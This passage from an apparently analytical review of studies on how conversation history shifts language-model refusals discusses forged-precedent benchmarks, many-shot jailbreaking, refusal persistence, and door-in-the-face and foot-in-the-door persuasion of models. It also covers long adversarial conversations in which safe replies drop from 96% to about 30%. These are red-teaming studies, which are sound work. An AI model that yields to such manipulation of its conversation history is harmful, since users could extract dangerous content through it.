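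Three models account for the decline. Out of 75 questions, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 72 compliant replies to 37, Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 67 to 20, and MiniMax M2.5 from 46 to 15. Together they gave 113 fewer compliant replies, more than the net drop of 102 across all eight models.

This comparison with the direct baseline is less well controlled than the one for forged precedents. The final message is worded differently from the original question and asks for something further, so a model may refuse it for reasons unrelated to the history. The conversation is also longer and has a different format. Yang and colleagues also wrote two versions of the dialogue that differ only in one remark, where the user says either that the earlier result has been reviewed or that it doesn't work. This well-controlled comparison gave a difference of 3 points in the main experiment, but nearly 10 points in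 the opposite direction in the repeat.

Provider filters also complicate the comparison. They blocked 29 of the direct questions and none of the questions asked after the dialogues. All 29 blocks were for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, the only two models whose compliance rose, by a net 22 replies. Fourteen of the 22 came from questions that a filter had blocked when the user asked directly, so much of these two models' apparent increase in willingness is a change in what the filter let through.

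Because the benign and high-risk questions had the same kind of history here, their results can be used to calculate both the criterion (c) and d'. Compliance fell from 199 to 180 of 200 for benign questions and from 102 to 64 for high-risk ones. Counting every outcome short of compliance as a refusal, c fell from 1.30 to 0.41 and d' from 2.55 to 1.75. The fall in d' is less certain because its starting value depends on a single benign question that one model did not fully answer. With five such cases, d' would have started at 1.93. c would still have fallen, so it is safer to describe the change as a lower threshold for refusing.

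Yang and colleagues suggest that the longer dialogue may help some models detect the combined purpose of the requests. Of the 105 replies that went from compliance to refusal, 57 mentioned the earlier conversation, compared with 14 of the 298 that stayed compliant. They identified these mentions with a word-matching rule chosen after seeing the data. They also note that compliance with benign questions fell, so recognizing harmful intent does not fully explain the change.

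### A hundred harmful answers in the context

A forged history can be much longer than two replies. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) found that many examples of compliance in the context made models more likely to comply. In a newer experiment, a long run of harmful answers caused almost no change in a model's broader behaviour.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, placed 100 exchanges of medical advice before each test question, presented as though the model, Qwen3.5-9B, had given the advice itself. Across the test conditions, the share of subtly harmful answers was 0%, 75%, 90% or 100%. The test questions covered willingness to seek extra resources, acceptance of human oversight and refusal of harmful requests. The model could reason step by step before it answered.

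The share of acceptable replies to the resource-seeking questions differed by at most one percentage point between a context with 100 harmful answers and one with 100 correct answers. With the harmful answers in the context, the model also gave no harmful reply to any new medical question it answered. Fine-tuning on the same kind of material did have an effect, with Qwen refusing 62% of harmful requests after training on 6,000 harmful answers, compared with 79% after training on correct answers to the same questions.

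This null result is stronger for resource-seeking than for refusals. For resource-seeking, Kaplan can rule out a shift of more than 2.5 points in either direction. The refusal test had only 35 requests and could reliably detect only shifts of about 11 points or more. It would probably have detected a change as large as the one forged refusals produced in 3R-Bench, but it could easily have missed one as small as the rise after forged acceptances.

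The harmful examples still had an effect. The model answered all 790 test questions when given correct examples, but with harmful ones, it reached its output limit before it finished reasoning on 55 of those questions and on 46 of 240 medical questions. References to being tested appeared in its reasoning for 75% of questions, up from 39% with correct examples. The null result covers only the questions the model finished, and nobody knows how it would have answered the rest.

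Kaplan ran the test with examples in the context only with reasoning on, which may also have hidden a shift. When Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen on data that was 75% harmful, resource-seeking changed by about 1 point with reasoning on and 30 points with reasoning off.

*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for other models. Harmful answers in earlier turns, on their own, led Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1 to give misaligned replies to unrelated questions 0% to 4.8% of the time. They had no effect on Qwen3.5.

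Neither study used quite the same kind of precedent as 3R-Bench. In Kaplan's test, the history contained bad answers to ordinary medical questions that a careful model would not have refused. The results are evidence against the idea that a model becomes indifferent to harm just by reading a lot of harmful text attributed to it, but they don't show what happens when it appears to have accepted many harmful requests.

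### How forged histories differ from real ones

With a forged history, the experimenter decides which questions were refused earlier. In real conversations, a model that has refused a question twice will often refuse it again because it tends to refuse that question anyway. A record of such conversations would show a strong link between one refusal and the next even if the earlier replies had no influence. 3R-Bench avoids this problem by attaching both precedents to each of the 50 ambiguous questions.

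The drawback is that some of the resulting conversations would rarely occur. Asked directly, the eight models refused outright in only 9 of 400 cases, so nearly all the forged refusals contradict what the model would have said. In practice, models mostly refuse questions they are already reluctant to answer, where compliance has less room to fall. The average fall of 17.5 points across all 50 questions may therefore not apply to the questions that models actually refuse.

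Models may also notice that earlier replies aren't theirs. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) first found harmless questions of taste on which a model always gave the same answer, then inserted a reply or reasoning favouring the opposite answer. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of these insertions as foreign, depending on where they were, and never identified unaltered text as foreign. In 28% of cases with a forged earlier turn, it went back to its own preference without identifying the turn as foreign. Models that simply continued a conversation almost never remarked on a replaced reply. So if a model doesn't object to a forged reply, an experimenter can't assume that the forgery worked.

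A model may process a forged reply differently from its own even if it doesn't detect the forgery. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had five models read answers to the same 20 prompts. Each model was more certain of the next word when reading its own answers than when reading another model's. Being told who wrote a text can also affect how a model responds. In *Who Flips?* (2026), seven models were shown an argument against an answer they had given. They changed their answer more often when told that the argument was their own earlier output than when it was presented anonymously, by 7.1 points on average. If models give less weight to replies that don't read like their own, forged histories would understate the effect of real earlier replies, but nobody has measured this for refusals.

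Another limitation is that the user's messages are fixed, while real users react to a refusal by rephrasing, explaining themselves or giving up. Li and colleagues, who edited replies in finished conversations without changing the user's messages, point out that their estimates leave out these reactions. Estimates from forged histories leave them out too. Experiments that keep the model's own replies in the conversation, as *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) does, are closer to ordinary use, but researchers can't control which questions the model refuses.

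*The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) provides some evidence from actual use. It traced the prompts people sent while generating stories, including those they sent again after a refusal. Among users who tried both ways, a resent prompt avoided refusal 7% of the time in the same conversation and 28% in a new one. This result points in the same direction as 3R-Bench, since the new conversation doesn't contain the earlier refusal. However, it doesn't contain the earlier request either, and users chose which prompts to retry and where. The gap could come from the model's own refusal, the repeated request or a filter that reads the whole thread.

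## Runs of similar questions and the persistence of refusal

Tests with forged histories don't show what happens when the earlier refusals in a conversation are the model's own. The closest test so far of repeating one kind of request within a conversation is *Old Habits Die Hard*, in which Simhi, Barez and colleagues gave models long runs of similar questions and kept every reply in the context.

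Simhi and colleagues took the questions for their refusal tests from two public collections. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) contains 440 unsafe requests, ten on each of 44 topics, and rewords each one in 20 ways. *Do-Not-Answer* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) contains instructions that a responsible model should not follow. Simhi and colleagues dropped very long prompts and built each conversation from questions close in meaning. The main analysis used sets of 100 conversations, each 20 turns long, with three open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 8B and GPT-OSS-20B. The next question never depended on the last reply, so the simulated user never argued with a refusal or followed up an answer.

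The experimenters wrote the opening example in every conversation. In the refusal tests, this example showed the assistant replying "I refuse to answer that question." All later precedents were the model's own replies.

### A conversation as a two-state chain

A Markov chain is a process that moves between a fixed set of states, where the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. In this case the states are refusing and complying. The researchers counted how often each kind of reply followed each other kind. These are the results for SORRY-Bench, averaged over the three models:

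| | Next reply refuses | Next reply complies |
|---|---|---|
| After a refusal | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| After a compliant reply | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The trace of this table is the sum of the two chances of staying in the same state, 0.90 + 0.67 = 1.57. If the next reply did not depend on the previous one, the two rows would be identical and the trace would be 1. A model that never switched would have a trace of 2, and one that switched every turn would have a trace of 0. Subtracting 1 from the trace gives the difference between the chance of refusal after a refusal and the chance after a compliant reply, which here is 57 percentage points.

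The table also implies a long-run refusal rate, which we can call π. In the long run, π has to reproduce itself from one turn to the next:

π = 0.90π + 0.33(1 − π), so π = 0.33 / 0.43 ≈ 77%

A run of refusals would last ten turns on average, and a run of compliant replies three. The chance of refusal would be 57 percentage points higher one turn after a refusal than one turn after a compliant reply. This gap would be multiplied by 0.57 with each further turn, falling to 32 points after two turns and 6 after five. At five turns, the chance of refusal would be 78% after a refusal and 72% after a compliant reply.

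These figures depend on how the researchers identified refusals. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a list, such as "I apologize" or "I am unable to". The list also includes "don't" and "do not", which are common in ordinary advice. In a manual check of 900 replies, covering refusal and the study's two other behaviours, 6.5% of the labels were wrong. Xie and colleagues had much less success with a similar method, which recognized 74.5% of the replies that people labelled as refusals and 65.9% of those they labelled as compliant.

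Random labelling errors tend to hide persistence, though. At the error rates Xie and colleagues found, the measured trace could not exceed about 1.16, even if a model never changed its answer within a conversation. A trace of 1.57 means either that the labels were considerably more accurate than those rates imply or that the errors came in runs, for instance because one topic requires a lot of advice beginning with "don't".

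### Refusal compared with sycophancy and hallucination

Simhi and colleagues ran the same analysis for sycophancy, which is telling users what they seem to want to hear, and for hallucination, which they measured as wrong answers to trivia questions. In one sycophancy set, the user gives a correct answer but doubts it, and in the other, the user gives a wrong answer and claims to be an expert.

| Behaviour | Questions | Trace | Angle |
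|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 52° |
| Refusal | Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 42° |
| Sycophancy | Correct answer, doubtful user | 1.33 | 22° |
| Sycophancy | Wrong answer, confident user | 1.14 | 25° |
| Hallucination | Natural Questions | 1.13 | 11° |
| Hallucination | TriviaQA | 1.12 | 11° |

Refusal was the most persistent behaviour by a wide margin. The researchers also tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, but left out the refusal questions because the providers' filters would have interfered. On the other four sets, the trace ranged from 1.02 to 1.23 for GPT-5 and from 0.99 to 1.40 for Opus. These values look broadly similar to those for the small open models, but they don't show whether refusals persist in either system.

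The angles in the table are calculated from the open models' internal activity. As a model reads text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, which we can picture as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers measured the angle between the typical arrow for refusals and the typical arrow for compliance, using a layer 85% of the way through the network. A wide angle means the network represents the two cases very differently.

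Across the 18 combinations of model and question set, the angle and the trace had a rank correlation of 0.78, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Simhi and colleagues call this a "geometric trap", in which a wide gap between the two states makes it hard for the model to leave its current one.

The correlation is weaker evidence for a trap than it first appears, because the 18 points cluster by behaviour and so largely repeat one comparison between refusal, sycophancy and hallucination. When the researchers mixed unrelated topics within a conversation, the average angles for refusal barely changed (53° and 41°) but the traces fell to 1.09 and 1.04, so a wide angle alone evidently doesn't keep a model in the same state.

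Simhi and colleagues also measured how far the arrow rotated when a model switched from refusing to complying or back. The rotation covered 94% of the gap in both directions in the SORRY-Bench conversations, but only 48% to 71% in the trivia conversations, where persistence was weakest. If incomplete rotation kept models in their current state, we would expect persistence to be stronger where the rotation was less complete. The researchers acknowledge that these transition results are mixed and that the correlation does not establish a cause.

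### How similar questions could produce the same numbers

Neighbouring questions in these conversations resemble each other, so a model might refuse several in a row because it would refuse each one even if it were asked alone. Economists have the same problem with unemployment. People who have been out of work are more likely to be out of work again, either because unemployment damaged their prospects or because they differed from other people to begin with. *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman, 1981) is a standard treatment of how to tell these explanations apart.

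Refusals cluster by topic even when there is no conversation history. Xie and colleagues put each SORRY-Bench request to 56 models separately. On average, the models fulfilled only 9% to 11% of the requests about harassment, sexual crimes and child-related crimes, while most models readily gave legal advice. Grouping requests by topic will therefore produce runs of refusals and runs of compliant replies.

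We can work out how much of the trace this could explain. Suppose that each conversation has its own refusal rate r, set entirely by its questions, and that the model ignores everything it said before. If m is the average of r across conversations, then

trace = 1 + Var(r) / [m(1 − m)]

A model with no memory can produce almost exactly the SORRY-Bench result. In an invented example, three quarters of the conversations are on topics the model refuses 95% of the time, and the rest are on topics it refuses 20% of the time. This gives a refusal rate of 0.90 after a refusal, a compliance rate of 0.68 after a compliant reply, and a trace of 1.58.

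Some neighbouring questions may have been the same request in different words, not just requests on the same topic. The researchers removed translation tasks from SORRY-Bench, which suggests that they used its rewordings as well as the 440 originals.

### What the controls can and cannot rule out

Mixing unrelated topics lowered the SORRY-Bench trace from 1.57 to 1.09. Simhi and colleagues conclude that carryover, the tendency of a behaviour at one turn to make itself more likely at the next, depends on a coherent topic. But mixing topics also separates similar questions, so the trace would have fallen even if earlier turns had no effect. In the mixed conversations, a refusal raised the chance of refusing the next, unrelated request by only about 9 percentage points for SORRY-Bench and 4 for Do-Not-Answer, and the variation between models on SORRY-Bench was larger than the increase itself.

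In two further arrangements, the correlation between trace and angle depended on whether adjacent questions were similar. It disappeared when conversations alternated between two topics, and returned, at 0.79, when the previous question was on the same topic but the one before that was not. We would expect this under either explanation, so these results also don't show which is correct.

The researchers also checked whether replies from two or three turns back mattered. A refusal was more likely after two refusals in a row than after a compliant reply and then a refusal, though this difference was much smaller than the effect of the latest reply. They take this to mean that longer runs of refusals make a model more likely to keep refusing. But the memoryless model in the invented example shows a difference too. It would refuse 94% of the time after two refusals and 55% of the time after a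 compliant reply and then a refusal, because two refusals are better evidence than one that the conversation is on a heavily refused topic.

The most informative control compares replies to the same question. The researchers cut each collection to 200 questions so that questions recurred more often, then looked at those Llama 3.1 had received both after a refusal and after a compliant reply. On SORRY-Bench, it refused 44% of the time after a refusal and 27% after a compliant reply. On Do-Not-Answer, it refused 17% and 12% of the time. These gaps of 17 and 5 points are far smaller than the gaps of 57 and 59 points in the main analysis.

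Refusal also no longer ranks first in this test. With the question fixed, the gaps in the two sets were 20 and 13 points for sycophancy, and about 3 points in each for hallucination. Refusal may have ranked first in the main analysis largely because a question's wording predicts refusal better than it predicts sycophancy or a wrong answer.

The comparison with the main analysis is rough. It covers one small model, and requiring a question to appear after both kinds of reply excludes questions whose neighbours are always refused, where history might work differently. The remaining gap could also come from the earlier question rather than the model's reply. A question that Llama refused was probably more alarming than one it answered, and that alone could have made the model cautious. Still, this is the study's best evidence that something in the history affects refusals.

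Llama's answers to repeated questions suggest that the effect is limited to a minority of requests. In the similar-topic conversations, Llama gave both a refusal and a compliant reply to 10% of the SORRY-Bench questions that came up more than once, and to 16% of those from Do-Not-Answer. The shares were about the same in the mixed conversations, at 8% and 17%.

None of these controls involves asking the same questions in fresh contexts. A researcher could easily do this by putting each question to the model alone, arranging the answers in the order of the original conversations and calculating the trace. Any difference between that figure and the higher one from the real conversations would be the effect of history. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* included a similar control, with all earlier turns deleted, though it measured answer quality. Replacing only the model's replies with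 neutral text, as Li and colleagues did, would then show how much of the effect came from the model's own earlier replies.

### How much persistence survives elsewhere

A similar analysis of human behaviour shows how misleading a pooled figure can be. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) studied how users respond to chatbots in nearly half a million exchanges. In the pooled data, users who had questioned or disputed one answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question or dispute the next. The estimate fell to −2.9 points after allowing for stable differences between conversations. Short conversations bias this kind of estimate, but it was still only +3.9 points in conversations with at least ten relevant exchanges.

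In a refusal study, that method could miss a lasting effect of the model's first reply, because an effect that persisted through the whole conversation would look like a stable difference between conversations. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable chatbot behaviour, shows how hard the two are to tell apart. When a model broke a design requirement in its opening reply, it broke the same one 69%, 67% and 68% of the time in its next three replies. If the influence of earlier replies faded, these rates would normally decline. The steady rates could reflect either a lasting effect of the first reply or a query that invites the same fault every time.

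There is good reason to expect a model's own replies to have some influence on its later ones. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, found that models repeat wrong answers already in their context, and that performance drops by a further 14% or more as the number of repeated mistakes goes from one to five. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) finds that agents in identical situations imitate their earlier responses more when the context is longer. In 3R-Bench, where the question was also identical, forged precedents changed compliance by 23 points. These results fit an effect of history on refusals of between 5 and 25 points better than one of 57.

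### Persistence in both directions

Even if history accounted for all 57 points, this kind of persistence would be neither sensitization nor desensitization to repeated requests, because the chance of refusal in the chain depends on the previous reply, not on the number of earlier requests. The model is as likely to refuse the twentieth question as the third if the reply just before each was the same. With the same kind of question, the same model would look sensitized after a refusal, which makes another refusal more likely, and desensitized after a compliant reply, which makes a refusal less likely.

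Chance differences in the early replies can affect later ones. If two users ask the same series of borderline questions, and the model happens to refuse the first question for one user and answer it for the other, their conversations could differ for several turns. In the chain, most of that difference is gone after five turns. It would last longer if the replies from two and three turns back also had their own influence.

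A persistent chain can also produce a trend that looks like desensitization. Every refusal conversation in this study opened with a forged refusal. A chain that treated this example like any other turn would refuse 90% of the time at the first real question, 84% at the second, 81% at the third and 78% at the fifth. This decline would come from the fading effect of the opening example, not from the model growing less cautious with repeated requests.

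Comparing overall refusal rates is a more useful way to see whether repetition itself changes caution. The SORRY-Bench chain settles at a refusal rate of about 77% when the questions are similar and about 73% when the topics are mixed. This 4-point difference gives little sign that a run of similar requests made these models much more or much less inclined to refuse, though the two kinds of conversation may not contain the same balance of topics, and neither includes harmless requests for comparison.

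## A smaller request after a larger one was refused

Forged refusals made the models in 3R-Bench less likely to comply, and carryover would have the same effect. People, by contrast, can become more likely to agree to a request after refusing a larger one. Cialdini and colleagues showed this in 1975 by asking students to spend two hours accompanying young offenders on a zoo visit. Of the students who received only this request, 16.7% agreed, compared with 50.0% of those who had first refused to volunteer regularly at a juvenile detention centre for two years. Making the larger request first is known as the door-in-the-face technique. The researchers proposed that people see the smaller request as a concession and feel obliged to make one in return.

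Genschow, Westfal and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Does social psychology persist over half a century?* (2021) and found similar rates. One of the researchers writes in SPSP's *Do social psychology findings persist over time* that they approached 410 people on a campus in Cologne. But the average effect across studies of the technique is much smaller. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025) reports a correlation between the technique and compliance of 0.14 when people only have to say yes, and 0.08 when they have to follow through. With two groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.14 would mean a rise from 16.7% to about 28%, and 0.08 a rise to about 23%. An earlier review, *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy* (2012), found no significant effect on what people actually did.

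### Four histories for the same request

In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) tested the technique on nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Every conversation ended with the same small request, word for word, after one of four histories:

- nothing, which gives the direct baseline
- a larger version of the same request, which the model usually refused
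- a harmless factual question on the same subject, which the model answered (the warm-up)
- the larger version of a request on a different subject, which the model usually refused

The earlier replies were the model's own, so the study avoids the problems of forged histories.

The 60 small requests all ask for a negative opinion about a kind of real institution, such as which advertising agency is most complacent about problems it has long known about. The larger version asks the model to rank every institution of that kind, call the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagrees. Jordan kept a request only if Claude Opus 5 refused it at least once in four direct attempts. Jordan then measured again how often the model complied when asked directly, so that chance refusals during selection could not make later compliance look like an increase.

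Two judge models, neither from the company that made the model under test, labelled each final reply without seeing the earlier turns. A reply counted as compliant only if both judges labelled it compliant, and partial answers counted as non-compliant. Each item was run ten times with each history. For each item, Jordan subtracted the compliance rate when the request was made directly from the rate after a given history, then averaged the 60 differences. In a separate check, the judges agreed with each other on 89 replies, and a human rater agreed with them on 81 of those.

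Two model-based coders agreed that 53 of the 60 items were refused because the model lacked grounds for an answer. They didn't agree on a moral objection for any item. The study therefore mostly measures how willing a model is to offer an opinion it can't support, rather than its threshold for refusing harmful requests. The study also has no harmful versions of the requests, so we can't calculate the criterion (c) or discriminability (d') from its results.

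### Opposite effects in different models

The table gives compliance rates for the small request. The last column comes from a second run, which had its own direct baseline.

| Model | Direct | After the warm-up | After the larger version | Change from direct (points) | Change after an unrelated refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% | +36.5 | +16.8 |
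| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% | +13.7 | +0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% | +25.8 | +10.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% | +16.7 | −6.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% | −16.0 | −30.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% | −15.5 | −23.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% | +5.2 | −12.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% | −23.0 | −25.8 |
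| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% | −2.2 | −11.8 |

After the larger request, compliance rose significantly in four Claude models and fell significantly in Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other two models showed no clear change. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro make the sharpest contrast, because they received the same requests and had similar compliance rates when asked directly. The change was more positive for Opus 5 than for Gemini on 50 of the 60 items, and more positive for Gemini on one.

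The sizes of these changes are harder to compare, because a model that starts near zero has little room to fall. In standard deviations, Opus 4.5 rose by 1.05, Opus 5 by 0.95 and Opus 4.8 by 0.84, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell by 1.44, more than any model rose. Opus 5 no longer has the largest gain on this scale. The conversion is rough because it treats all 60 items as one group, but it doesn't change the direction of any result.

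After a refusal, the Opus models were more likely to grant the next request and Gemini 3.1 Pro was less likely to, so results from one model may not hold for another. Knowing which company made a model doesn't reliably predict the direction of the effect either, since Haiku 4.5 went the opposite way from the other Claude models. Eight of the nine model names refer to services whose underlying model the provider can change, so the results describe those services as they were in August 2026.

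Outside refusals, too, an earlier answer can push a later one in either direction. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, fixed a model's yes-or-no answer to one question and measured the effect on its answer to another question about the same thing. Across 22 open-weight models, the first answer pushed the second the opposite way on more questions in models trained to follow instructions than in their counterparts without that training. In one model, changing only the system prompt reversed the sign of the internal circuit involved.

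Some of Opus 5's gain isn't an effect of refusing, because it fully refused the larger request in only 57.5% of conversations. In the others, it often gave part or all of the ranking, and a model that has just ranked a whole industry has little reason to withhold a single name. Opus 5 complied with the small request 42.3% of the time after a full refusal and about 97% to 98% of the time otherwise, for an overall rate of 65.8%.

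When Jordan compared rates on the same items, the gain after a full refusal was 27 or 34 points, depending on the weighting. The simple difference between 42.3% and the direct rate of 29.3% is only 13 points, which understates the gain because the items that Opus 5 fully refused in their larger form were also ones it seldom answered directly. The same-item figures are less reliable than the main result because the model's own behaviour determined which conversations they include, but they still make it unlikely that partial answers explain the whole gain.

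### The effect of a harmless question

The warm-up consisted of harmless requests that the model had answered, such as a question about what services advertising agencies offer. It lowered compliance in all nine models, by 3.7 to 34.5 points, and the drop was statistically significant in seven. The pooled estimate is a drop of 17.8 points.

Jordan doesn't establish why compliance fell. Perhaps a model that has just given a neutral, factual answer tends to stay neutral, which would make it less willing to name the worst company in an industry. A fall in compliance after earlier messages isn't necessarily a response to repeated requests or signs of bad intent.

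This effect could easily have reversed the study's conclusion. The researcher could reasonably have used the warm-up as the baseline, so that both conversations had the same number of turns. Gemini 3.1 Pro would then have gained 1 point instead of losing 23, and Haiku 4.5 would have gained 13.5 points instead of losing 16. All nine models would have appeared more willing after the larger request. Comparing against the warm-up shows which of the two histories leads to more compliance, but only the direct baseline shows whether either history made the model more or less willing than it was to begin with.

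Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, found a similar problem when models judge many items in one conversation. Twelve models gave yes-or-no verdicts on code, online comments and meals, either in a fresh conversation or after earlier verdicts that were mostly yes, mostly no or balanced. The history shifted the verdicts by about five percentage points on average, and by roughly twice as much on items where the model's answer had varied without any history. Even a balanced history made "no" more likely. The shift was not measurably larger after 50 earlier verdicts than after 5. Temkit recommends a fresh conversation for each item.

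### Refusing something unrelated

The condition with an unrelated refusal tests whether the main result occurs because the model has just refused something or because the new request is a smaller version of what it refused. To keep the comparison fair, each larger request opened the same number of conversations in both conditions. A model's refusal rate for each larger request differed by at most 1.7 points between the conditions.

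After refusing an unrelated request, five models complied significantly less often with the smaller request, Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 complied more often, and the other two showed no clear change. All nine complied more often after refusing a related larger request than after refusing an unrelated one. The difference ranged from 0.7 to 22.8 points and was significant in seven models.

In the second run, Opus 5 complied 27.2% of the time when asked directly, 44.0% after an unrelated refusal and 65.5% after the refusal of a larger, related request. The rates for Haiku 4.5 were 30.8%, 0.3% and 12.7%, so asking for less recovered part of the drop that followed a refusal. Asking for less therefore raised compliance in both models, but an earlier refusal by itself raised it in Opus 5 and lowered it in Haiku 4.5.

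People can also become less willing to agree to a request after refusing an unrelated one. In *To comply or not comply* (1975), 21.9% of people agreed to a moderate request from one organization after receiving a very large request from another, compared with 33.3% of those who received no earlier request. The parallel to the model conversations is loose, because in those the same user made the later request, on a different subject.

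Jordan suggests that a model tends to stay consistent with the refusal it has already written. A model that declined to present a ranking as objective fact can still offer a tentative opinion without contradicting itself. Some models leave room for this by ending their refusals with an offer to do something else. Opus 5 did so in 90.1% of its replies to the larger request, compared with 66.2% for Haiku 4.5.

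In a separate set of items, models complied more often when their reply to the larger request had already offered help that covered the smaller one. But this link disappeared after accounting for what the smaller request asked for and whether the model had actually refused the larger one. A better test, which Jordan proposes but did not run, would give a model the same refusal with and without the offer.

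### Requests from public benchmarks

All 60 opinion requests follow one template, and Jordan states that the results support no claims about other kinds of request. A second experiment shows why this limit matters. Six models responded to 7,664 requests from ten public test sets. For each model, Jordan then selected requests outside the clearly harmful group that the model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. This produced 399 combinations of model and request, each tested in one conversation per history.

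Asking for the larger version first did not significantly raise compliance in any model. Opus 5's compliance fell by 13.3 points, but with only 30 requests the interval runs from a fall of 33.3 to a rise of 6.7, which is too wide to establish that the effect reversed. Still, there was no sign of a gain like the one on the opinion items. The warm-up effect did not carry over either. A harmless question left compliance about the same or slightly higher, but an unrelated refusal lowered it in every model with at least 20 requests.

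Filters also distort refusal rates on these test sets. During the first screening, a provider's filter blocked 794 of the requests sent to Opus 5, while the model itself wrote 790 refusals. About half of the apparent refusals a user would have seen were provider blocks. Jordan excluded blocked requests when selecting items for the second experiment.

One obvious difference between the two sets is that the opinion items ask for a single judgement, while most of the refused benchmark requests ask for something usable, such as instructions, code or a message to send. Jordan had 265 of the requests for usable material rewritten to ask for an explanation of the same topic, and put each new version to the model four times with no history. The models never refused 263 of them. If rewriting had made no difference, we would expect about 29 to have never been refused.

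This is strong evidence that what a request asks for affects whether a model answers it. A milder request that succeeds after a refusal might therefore have succeeded without the earlier refusal. But the test did not include rewordings that still asked for usable material, so other changes in wording may have contributed to the result.

There is much less evidence that the effect of an earlier refusal depends on what the request asks for. In one comparison across six models, asking for the larger version first raised compliance by 20.5 points for requests that sought only a view or an explanation and lowered it by 11.7 points for requests that sought something usable. However, the comparison included only one attempt at each request with each conversation history. A test on Haiku 4.5 with ten attempts per request found a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant.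 Across all 39 model-request pairs in which the request clearly sought only a view or an explanation, compliance rose by an average of 6.4 points (interval −4.6 to +17.7).

### When the smaller request comes first

In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested the reverse order as part of a study of 126,000 conversations with Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. After first complying with an easier, related request, the models complied with the objectionable one 83% of the time on average, compared with 47% in the control condition. Psychologists attribute the same pattern in people to commitment, the wish to act consistently with one's past actions.

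The effect also varied by model here. According to Jordan, the earlier acceptance raised the share of replies that weren't refusals by 33.1 percentage points in GPT-5 mini and 15.9 in Haiku 4.5. The increase for GPT-5 mini far exceeds its 5.2-point change after the larger opinion request, but the two studies used different requests and definitions of compliance, so the comparison doesn't show that acceptances influence models more than refusals do.

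Haiku 4.5's results in both studies fit carryover, with more compliance after an acceptance and less after a refusal. The Opus models became more willing after a refusal, but the persuasion study did not include them, so it does not show whether an earlier acceptance would also make them more willing.

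## Persistent pressure and drift over dozens of turns

A user who wants a harmful answer may keep asking long after a second attempt. The door-in-the-face study stops after two steps. *Old Habits Die Hard* uses 20-turn conversations, but the user's messages don't respond to the model's replies. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis had a simulated user pursue one harmful aim through 50 follow-up messages. The models gave far fewer safe replies by the end, but the study doesn't show how much of the decline comes from repetition.

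### Fifty-one replies to one persistent user

Salmani and Lewis tested three open-weight models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Google's Gemma 4 26B. Each conversation opened with one of two fixed requests, either for specialized medical advice or for dangerous information about weapons. A second copy of the same model then played a user who kept pursuing the same request. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, labelled each reply safe or unsafe. The researchers published neither the requests nor the transcripts.

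Conversation length is measured here as "depth", the number of messages after the opening request. The assistant writes the messages at odd depths and the simulated user writes those at even depths, so a conversation of depth 101 has 51 replies and 50 follow-ups.

For short conversations, the researchers generated two versions of every message down to depth 11, the assistant's sixth reply. This produced a tree of 2,048 complete conversations, and they built ten trees for each model and request. The number of branches doubles with every message, so for long conversations they sampled single paths instead, 2,500 for each model and request.

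| Model | Request | Safe at first reply | Safe at depth 11 | Safe at depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Averaged over the six rows, the share of safe replies fell from 96% to 49% by the sixth reply, then to 30.5% by the fifty-first. Most of the decline happened within the length of an ordinary conversation, at about 9 percentage points per reply up to the sixth reply and 0.4 points per reply afterwards.

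The starting rates are less precise than the later ones. Each tree has only two first replies, so ten trees give 20 for each model and request. Gemma's 85% is 17 out of 20, with a 95% interval from 64% to 95%. The rates fell too far for this imprecision to change the direction of the results. The bigger limitation is that the thousands of conversations came from only two requests, so the results could be quite different for other requests. Salmani and Lewis describe the study as a proof of concept.

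A reply labeled safe also isn't necessarily a refusal, since the classifier could give that label to a harmless alternative or a confused answer. No human checked the labels. The researchers mention comparing labels made with and without the earlier conversation, but they don't report the results.

### When the user's messages look safer

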